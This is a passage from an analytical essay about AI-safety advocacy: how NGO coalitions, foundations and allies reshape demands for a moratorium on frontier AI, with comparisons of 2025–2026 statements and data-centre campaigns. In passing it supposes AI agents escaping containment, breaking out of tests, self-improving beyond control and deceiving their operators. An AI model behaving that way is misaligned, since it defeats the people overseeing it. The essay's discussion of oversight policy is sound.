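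Dedicated groups can also survive by joining older ones. The American campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons helped fill New York's Central Park with protesters in 1982. Public interest later fell, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, a disarmament group from the 1950s. Their successor, Peace Action, still exists.

AI campaigners haven't yet been through such a decline. Türk was still pressing the issue on 19 November, when he complained that a few companies governed AI in an "almost mediaeval way", according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*. But that was only two months after his letter, and AI was still in the news. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training a new model by at least six weeks, and the heads of OpenAI published an essay calling for limits on superintelligence. Nobody knows yet what Türk's office, or the NGOs that signed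 in September, will do after a year without an escaped agent or an alarming essay.

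## Control of the message and the risk of dilution

An established group that keeps working on AI for years may stop asking for a limit on frontier models because its members, donors or older campaigns give it a reason to prefer another demand. Supporters of dedicated organizations regard this as the main drawback of working with partners. Events since late 2025 only partly support this concern. In September 2026 a coalition that presented itself as the work of established groups asked for a stricter halt than the Future of Life Institute had, but gave different reasons and set different conditions for ending it.

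### How partners change a demand

In 1986 the sociologist David Snow and three colleagues argued that movements win supporters mostly by connecting their cause to things people already care about. They distinguished several ways of doing this, including frame bridging and frame extension.

In frame bridging, organizers link two compatible frames whose supporters have had little contact. A human rights lawyer may believe that companies must answer for harm they could have foreseen, and an AI researcher may believe that companies are about to build something they cannot control. Both can sign a call for independent inspectors without changing their minds. Volker Türk did something similar in his letter of September 2026, which AFP reported warned of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". AI researchers normally use "existential risk" for something that could kill everyone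 or permanently ruin humanity's future. Türk's phrase could also cover the loss of privacy or work, so each audience could find its own concern in it.

In frame extension, a movement broadens its account of the problem to include concerns that were incidental to it but matter to potential recruits. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute did this when he presented the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, he described superintelligence as something that "by definition, can replace every human job", a prospect that can concern workers who have never thought about extinction.

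Bridging can leave each partner's demand unchanged, but extension usually adds demands, because people who join over jobs or children expect the movement to ask for something on those issues. Snow and Robert Benford later reviewed studies in which extension had caused quarrels inside movements about ideological purity and who was responsible for what.

Philip Selznick described a stronger mechanism, co-optation, in his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. He defined it as taking outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to the organization. Congress had created the Authority in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. To win local support, its managers let the agricultural colleges and their allies in the main farmers' organization run much of its farm programme. The agency got the support, but it came to defend the interests of better-off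 farmers, even against other federal agencies. Selznick added that some organizations share only public responsibility with the outsiders and keep the power.

On Selznick's account, partners are most likely to change a campaign if they can alter its text or budget. The groups that agreed with "the spirit" of the Declaration gained little control over the institute's later work. The Pro-Human AI Coalition's steering committee presumably has real power, and the coalition's aims don't include a moratorium. That fits the account, though outsiders can't tell whether the institute ever proposed a moratorium.

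### The moratorium statement of September 2026

Three years earlier, rights groups had been wary of the whole subject. When more than 350 AI professionals compared the risk of extinction to pandemics and nuclear war in May 2023, Amnesty International replied in *Global* (2023) that some of them were building the technology and had the power to make it beneficial. Amnesty recommended human rights due diligence, in which companies look for harm they might cause and act to prevent it. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, a group of organizations conceded that frontier models might have prompted the meeting, but stressed systems that already influenced people's pay, benefits and treatment at borders, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*.

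By 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organizations and experts were ready to ask for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. In the text published by Media Rights Agenda, they write that experts warn of an existential threat to humanity. They then list harms that AI is already causing, including mass fraud and the loss of entry-level jobs. Their demands are addressed to three audiences:

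- **Governments** should impose a moratorium on the development, financing and sale of frontier models, and begin negotiating a binding international agreement.
- **AI companies** should immediately stop developing, deploying and selling these models, and co-operate fully with independent regulators and assessors.
- **Investors** should pause financing, disclose how much they have invested, and press the companies they own to stop.

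The demand on investors is unusual. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 and 2025 letters include nothing like it, although frontier AI developers need enormous amounts of outside money. Established groups know how to make such demands. Corporate accountability groups, for example, have long lobbied pension funds about mining and tobacco companies.

The signatories want the moratorium to last until five conditions are met:

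1. **Independent oversight and certification.** Independent assessors must check advanced models against internationally agreed safety and human rights standards before release. Certification must cover effective ways to contain a model and shut it down.
2. **Transparency on safety.** Companies must disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents, known risks, failed tests and corrective action.
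3. **Human rights and environmental due diligence.** Companies must prevent and address harm throughout the AI value chain, and both they and their executives must face civil and criminal liability.
4. **A ban on dangerous capabilities.** Governments must prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun attempts to contain it.
5. **Strict controls in critical sectors,** including health and finance.

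The third condition is the remedy Amnesty recommended in 2023, with criminal penalties added. The danger that worried these groups had changed more than the solution they preferred, as one would expect from frame bridging.

The general call covers deployment, but the demand on governments is carelessly worded and mentions financing instead. It is therefore unclear whether governments should order companies to switch off frontier models that millions of people already use, or only stop new ones.

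### Who was behind it

The most likely convener is the Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks how companies treat people. It publicized the call, and the next day it published its article *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse* in its opinion section. The call also uses terms from the Centre's field, "due diligence" and "value chains". This evidence is circumstantial, and another organization may have drafted the call.

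Media Rights Agenda says it joined other members of IFEX, an international network of free expression groups, along with other organizations and individuals. The signatories say they work on civil liberties, education, corporate conduct, the environment, digital and labour rights, and racial and gender justice.

The most famous NGOs were not necessarily among the signatories. The September text links to a June 2026 joint statement on AI in warfare, which Amnesty International and more than 200 other organizations and individuals supported, according to Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*. That link doesn't make Amnesty or Access Now a supporter of the moratorium. If the headline figure of "60+" is roughly right, more than half of the June supporters did not sign in September. Some may have disagreed. Others may have had too little time, since the final text refers to AI developers'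 acceptance of a slowdown and Dario Amodei had published his essay only 17 days earlier.

The June demand was also much easier for a rights group to adopt. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asked companies and states to stop providing AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A company could comply by giving up some military contracts and still train a larger model than ever.

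Dedicated organizations had no conspicuous part in the September call. Its signatories do not mention AI safety when describing their fields, whereas the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all appear by name on the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The call's condition about self-improvement resembles the dedicated organizations' concerns, but Türk had asked for limits on self-improvement two weeks earlier, so the drafters could have taken the condition from him.

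### Three texts compared

One dedicated organization, the Future of Life Institute, organized the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and controlled its text. The central sentence is only 30 words long. More than 800 people had signed the statement by its release, according to People Matters, a human resources publication. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, lists Susan Rice, a Democratic former national security adviser, and Glenn Beck, a conservative commentator, among the signatories. By contrast, the Pro-Human AI Declaration came out of workshops with partners, and the September statement came from the established groups themselves.

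| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration | September 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity to be halted** | Developing superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Developing, financing, deploying and selling frontier AI |
| **Conditions for lifting the halt** | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable; strong public buy-in | The same two | Certification, transparency, due diligence, a ban on uncontrollable capabilities, controls in critical sectors |
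| **Harms named** | Economic obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security risks, extinction | Among others, AI monopolies, chatbots that harm children, AI content that passes for human work | Existential threat, fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and wealth |
| **Share on loss of control** | 3 of 8 harms; 1 of 2 conditions | 1 of 5 headings | 1 of 7 harms; 1 of 5 conditions and part of another |

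The shares are rough, because a reader could group the harms differently or count disempowerment as an economic problem. Still, the dedicated organization's text was already fairly broad. Only three of the eight harms it lists concern people losing control to machines, and even in its central sentence the organization asks for public consent as well as safety.

The established groups asked for far more, because their moratorium would stop the next ordinary models and perhaps take current ones off the market. This counts against the view that established organizations always soften a demand. However, signing a strong demand is as easy as signing a weak one, and few of the signatories will ever have to negotiate with OpenAI.

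Their conditions for ending the halt differ just as much. Nobody has said who would certify a "broad scientific consensus" or how many people make up "strong public buy-in", so the October 2025 ban could last a very long time. Most of the September conditions describe laws and institutions, which a legislature could put in place one by one, so that list would be more useful to a government that wanted to restart development.

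Someone who fears superintelligence could object that the September halt might end too early. The first condition requires certification before release, but a model might escape, or help build a more dangerous successor, while the company was still using it internally. The fourth condition would have to prevent this, and it depends on regulators knowing in advance which capabilities nobody can control. The halt might also last longer than that person wants, for instance if companies had solved the control problem but not the environmental one.

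The petition from WeMove Europe shows how easily conditions multiply. The organization first asks for a pause until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe, and later for a pause until "a global treaty is drafted". Governments can draft a treaty that never enters into force, so these are very different conditions for ending a pause. The organization also wants stronger data protection and AI that serves ecological and social ends rather than investors. It asks companies to prove that their most powerful systems are safe before they "build or release them", which is more careful than the September groups' wording because it would cover models that are never released.

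### Campaigns against data centres

A group can also dilute the goal by campaigning hard against a substitute that is related to frontier AI but fits its existing work better. For environmental groups, the obvious substitute is data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

In December 2025 more than 230 organizations, including Food & Water Watch, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, wrote to Congress asking for a national moratorium on new data centres. Their reasons were rising electricity bills, heavy water use, pollution and the climate. The argument depended little on what the computers were doing. The organizations complained about cryptocurrency as well as AI, and a data centre that mines bitcoin raises a neighbour's electricity bill as much as one that trains a frontier model.

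That month Senator Bernie Sanders also called for a moratorium on new data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. That reason is much closer to the case for slowing frontier AI than those in the environmental groups' letter, but it led to the same demand.

Other established groups have different complaints about data centres. The Elders' *Governments must act now* lists data centres' electricity use among three areas for urgent action, alongside peace and security, and human rights. Two coalitions from the Global South, with 45 and 26 member organizations, object to who owns the data centres. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, they wrote in a joint statement in July 2026 that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity. Building more data centres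 in Africa and Latin America could answer that complaint without slowing AI down.

### Whether fewer data centres would slow frontier AI

The effect of a limit on data centres depends on how large an area it covers. A county that refuses a permit mostly sends the developer to the next county. A state that refuses can likewise send the developer to a neighbouring state, which may offer tax breaks to attract the project. The residents get what they wanted, but the company still trains its model a few months later.

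A national moratorium in the United States would be much harder to avoid, because the leading American companies have most of their computers there. They could still put newer chips into existing buildings, finish sites that already have permits, or build abroad. Countries with cheap energy and friendly governments, such as the United Arab Emirates, already want the business. If the computers moved abroad, American regulators might also find them harder to inspect.

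A rough calculation gives an idea of the largest plausible effect. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that developers were using about four times as much computing power each year to train leading models, or slightly more. It also estimated that better methods reduced the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these multiply "effective" computing power by about 4 × 3 = 12 a year. If nobody anywhere could add computers but methods kept improving, the figure would be 3. Researchers usually find that performance rises with the logarithm of computing power, so progress would continue at about this fraction of its former speed:

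ln 3 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.44

On those numbers, even a complete worldwide freeze on new computers would slow progress by slightly more than half. The slowdown could be greater, because researchers need computers to discover better methods. It could be smaller at first, because a company can train a larger model on computers that had been serving its customers. A moratorium that covered only one country or exempted existing buildings would slow progress less than either estimate.

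Limits on power and water would do even less, since companies can often meet them without giving up computing power. They can build their own gas turbines, pay for new transmission lines or install cooling systems that reuse water, though some of these cooling systems use more electricity. A campaign that began over household bills might reasonably declare victory once companies agreed to pay their full share of grid costs.

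These campaigns can also help indirectly. Delays raise costs, and a politician who has opposed a data centre may find it easier to oppose the company that wanted it. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, lists widespread opposition to data centres among the pressures that might have led Amodei to propose industry standards before governments imposed their own. Ten months after its December letter, Food & Water Watch went further and became a partner in the walkout to freeze AI. For at least one environmental group, then, the substitute demand did not prevent the larger one. It would be useful to know how many of the letter's other signatories have done the same.

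### How money steers the agenda

Foundations can change what a group campaigns on without telling it to drop anything. They announce subjects, and groups write proposals that match.

The largest example is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations announced in October 2025. They promised $500 million over five years. The ten are:

- the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network
- the Ford, Mellon and Packard foundations
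- the Mozilla, Kapor and Lumina foundations
- the Doris Duke Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment

They chose five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Members planned to make co-ordinated grants of their own from autumn 2025 and to begin making grants from a pooled fund in 2026. Loss of control to AI was not one of the five areas, though work on it could fit under security.

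Spent evenly over five years, the $500 million fund would come to $100 million a year. That is more than twice the Future of Life Institute's total spending in 2025, and nearly four times what it gave to other charities. The whole fund is 100 times as large as the institute's programme for reaching unions, parents and faith groups.

A teachers' union might have time for only one funded project on AI. It could ask Humanity AI to support work on chatbots in classrooms, which its members discuss every week and which fits the fund's education heading. Or it could ask a dedicated organization to support work on frontier models, which it would first have to explain to its members. The union could choose the classroom project without any outside pressure. It would then hire staff who know about classrooms, and its next proposal would probably be about classrooms too.

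Money for work on present harms doesn't always come at the expense of work on frontier AI. Many of these groups would never have taken up the larger danger, and most of the foundations funded technology policy, education or the arts before anyone there worried about superintelligence. The money can also prepare a group to work on frontier AI later. Public Citizen spent 2025 on deepfakes and health insurance, and the staff and expertise it had built up presumably helped when it decided to sue over frontier models.

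Dedicated funders also steer their partners, as the Future of Life Institute's grant conditions show. The complaint that the ten foundations distort the agenda also applies to the institute, which tries to do the same on a smaller budget. Omidyar Network works with both groups, since it helped found Humanity AI and sits on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition.

### The case for broad demands

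Defenders of broad coalitions say worries about dilution are exaggerated, because the same laws would often deal with both present harms and loss of control. If a company must report serious incidents, regulators will learn about a chatbot that encourages suicide and an agent that breaks out of a test. An independent assessor with access to a model can look for racial bias and attempts to deceive its operators. Liability gives executives a reason to be careful about both kinds of risk. Four of the five September conditions would be at least somewhat useful to someone who cared only about extinction.

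Ramos argues that the July attack on Hugging Face raises questions of accountability, liability and redress, and that companies shouldn't be the only ones to judge the risks of products they profit from. A consumer advocate could make the same arguments about a faulty car, so a legislator who accepts them on consumer protection grounds has accepted the same arguments as one who is worried about frontier AI.

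The argument is fairly strong while a campaign asks for inspections and liability, but weaker once it asks for a halt. A legislature lacking time or courage could pass age limits, labels on AI content and limits on workplace surveillance, but leave out the halt. Broad coalitions therefore risk winning only their easier demands, after which many members would have no reason to stay.

A long list of reasons can also make a coalition narrower. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both supported the 30-word statement because it required them to agree on almost nothing else. Signatories who introduce themselves by mentioning gender, racial and environmental justice will attract more progressive organizations, but probably few conservative ones. Dawn reports that the Declaration's list included both conservatives and unions. Its text attracted both by addressing monopolies and children, subjects on which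 the American left and right already agreed to some extent. Because either party may control Congress, the choice of additional reasons could matter more than their number.

Drafters can limit dilution without refusing partners. They can accept partners' differing reasons for support as long as the text specifies which activity must stop, what would allow it to restart, and who decides whether that condition has been met. Of the texts compared above, the Statement on Superintelligence is clearest about what must stop, the September statement is more specific about what would allow a restart, and all of them are weak on who decides.

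### How dedicated organizations drift

Dedicated organizations have no older causes to protect, but they change their messages too. Donors, volunteers and political allies each give them reasons to.

A donor who can end most of a group's work doesn't need to ask for a change of message, because the staff will keep that power in mind anyway. The Future of Life Institute depends on one related foundation and has so far kept its demand for a ban on superintelligence, which the Pro-Human AI Declaration repeats. But the institute now says much more alongside that demand. The web page with Aguirre's September 2026 reply to world leaders also advertised four recent projects, and only one, an index of AI safety, had a name that referred to safety. The others were the Declaration, the Pro-Human Assembly and the "Protect What's Human" campaign. Dawn reports that the campaign's advertisements targeted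 voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, where the institute said people were already feeling AI's economic effects.

This is frame extension by a dedicated organization, though it is a smaller change than the names suggest. In its March 2023 letter, the institute had already asked whether machines should be allowed to spread propaganda and automate people's jobs. It now also campaigns for remedies to those problems, such as labels on AI content, and some of its effort must go into them.

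Volunteers create a similar pressure. If around half of PauseAI's recruits care more about other complaints than about extinction, as one of its Australian directors estimated, its local groups will tend to hold the events those people want to attend. Volunteers may still lack enthusiasm for the official demand even though the shared charter can stop their chapter from adopting a different one.

Political allies may change a campaign's message fastest, because the campaign group cannot edit what they say. When the Labour peer Hunt took up the demand for a prohibition on superintelligence, the introduction above his article, which an editor may have written, described his proposal as a pause on developing "the world's most advanced AI models". Such a pause would also stop models well short of superintelligence. Hunt argues mostly from national security, warning that countries racing to build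 superintelligence could lose control of their own military systems. He also asks governments to build in safeguards so that development "only proceeds in a safe and controllable manner". A minister who wanted to avoid a ban could quote that clause and promise safeguards.
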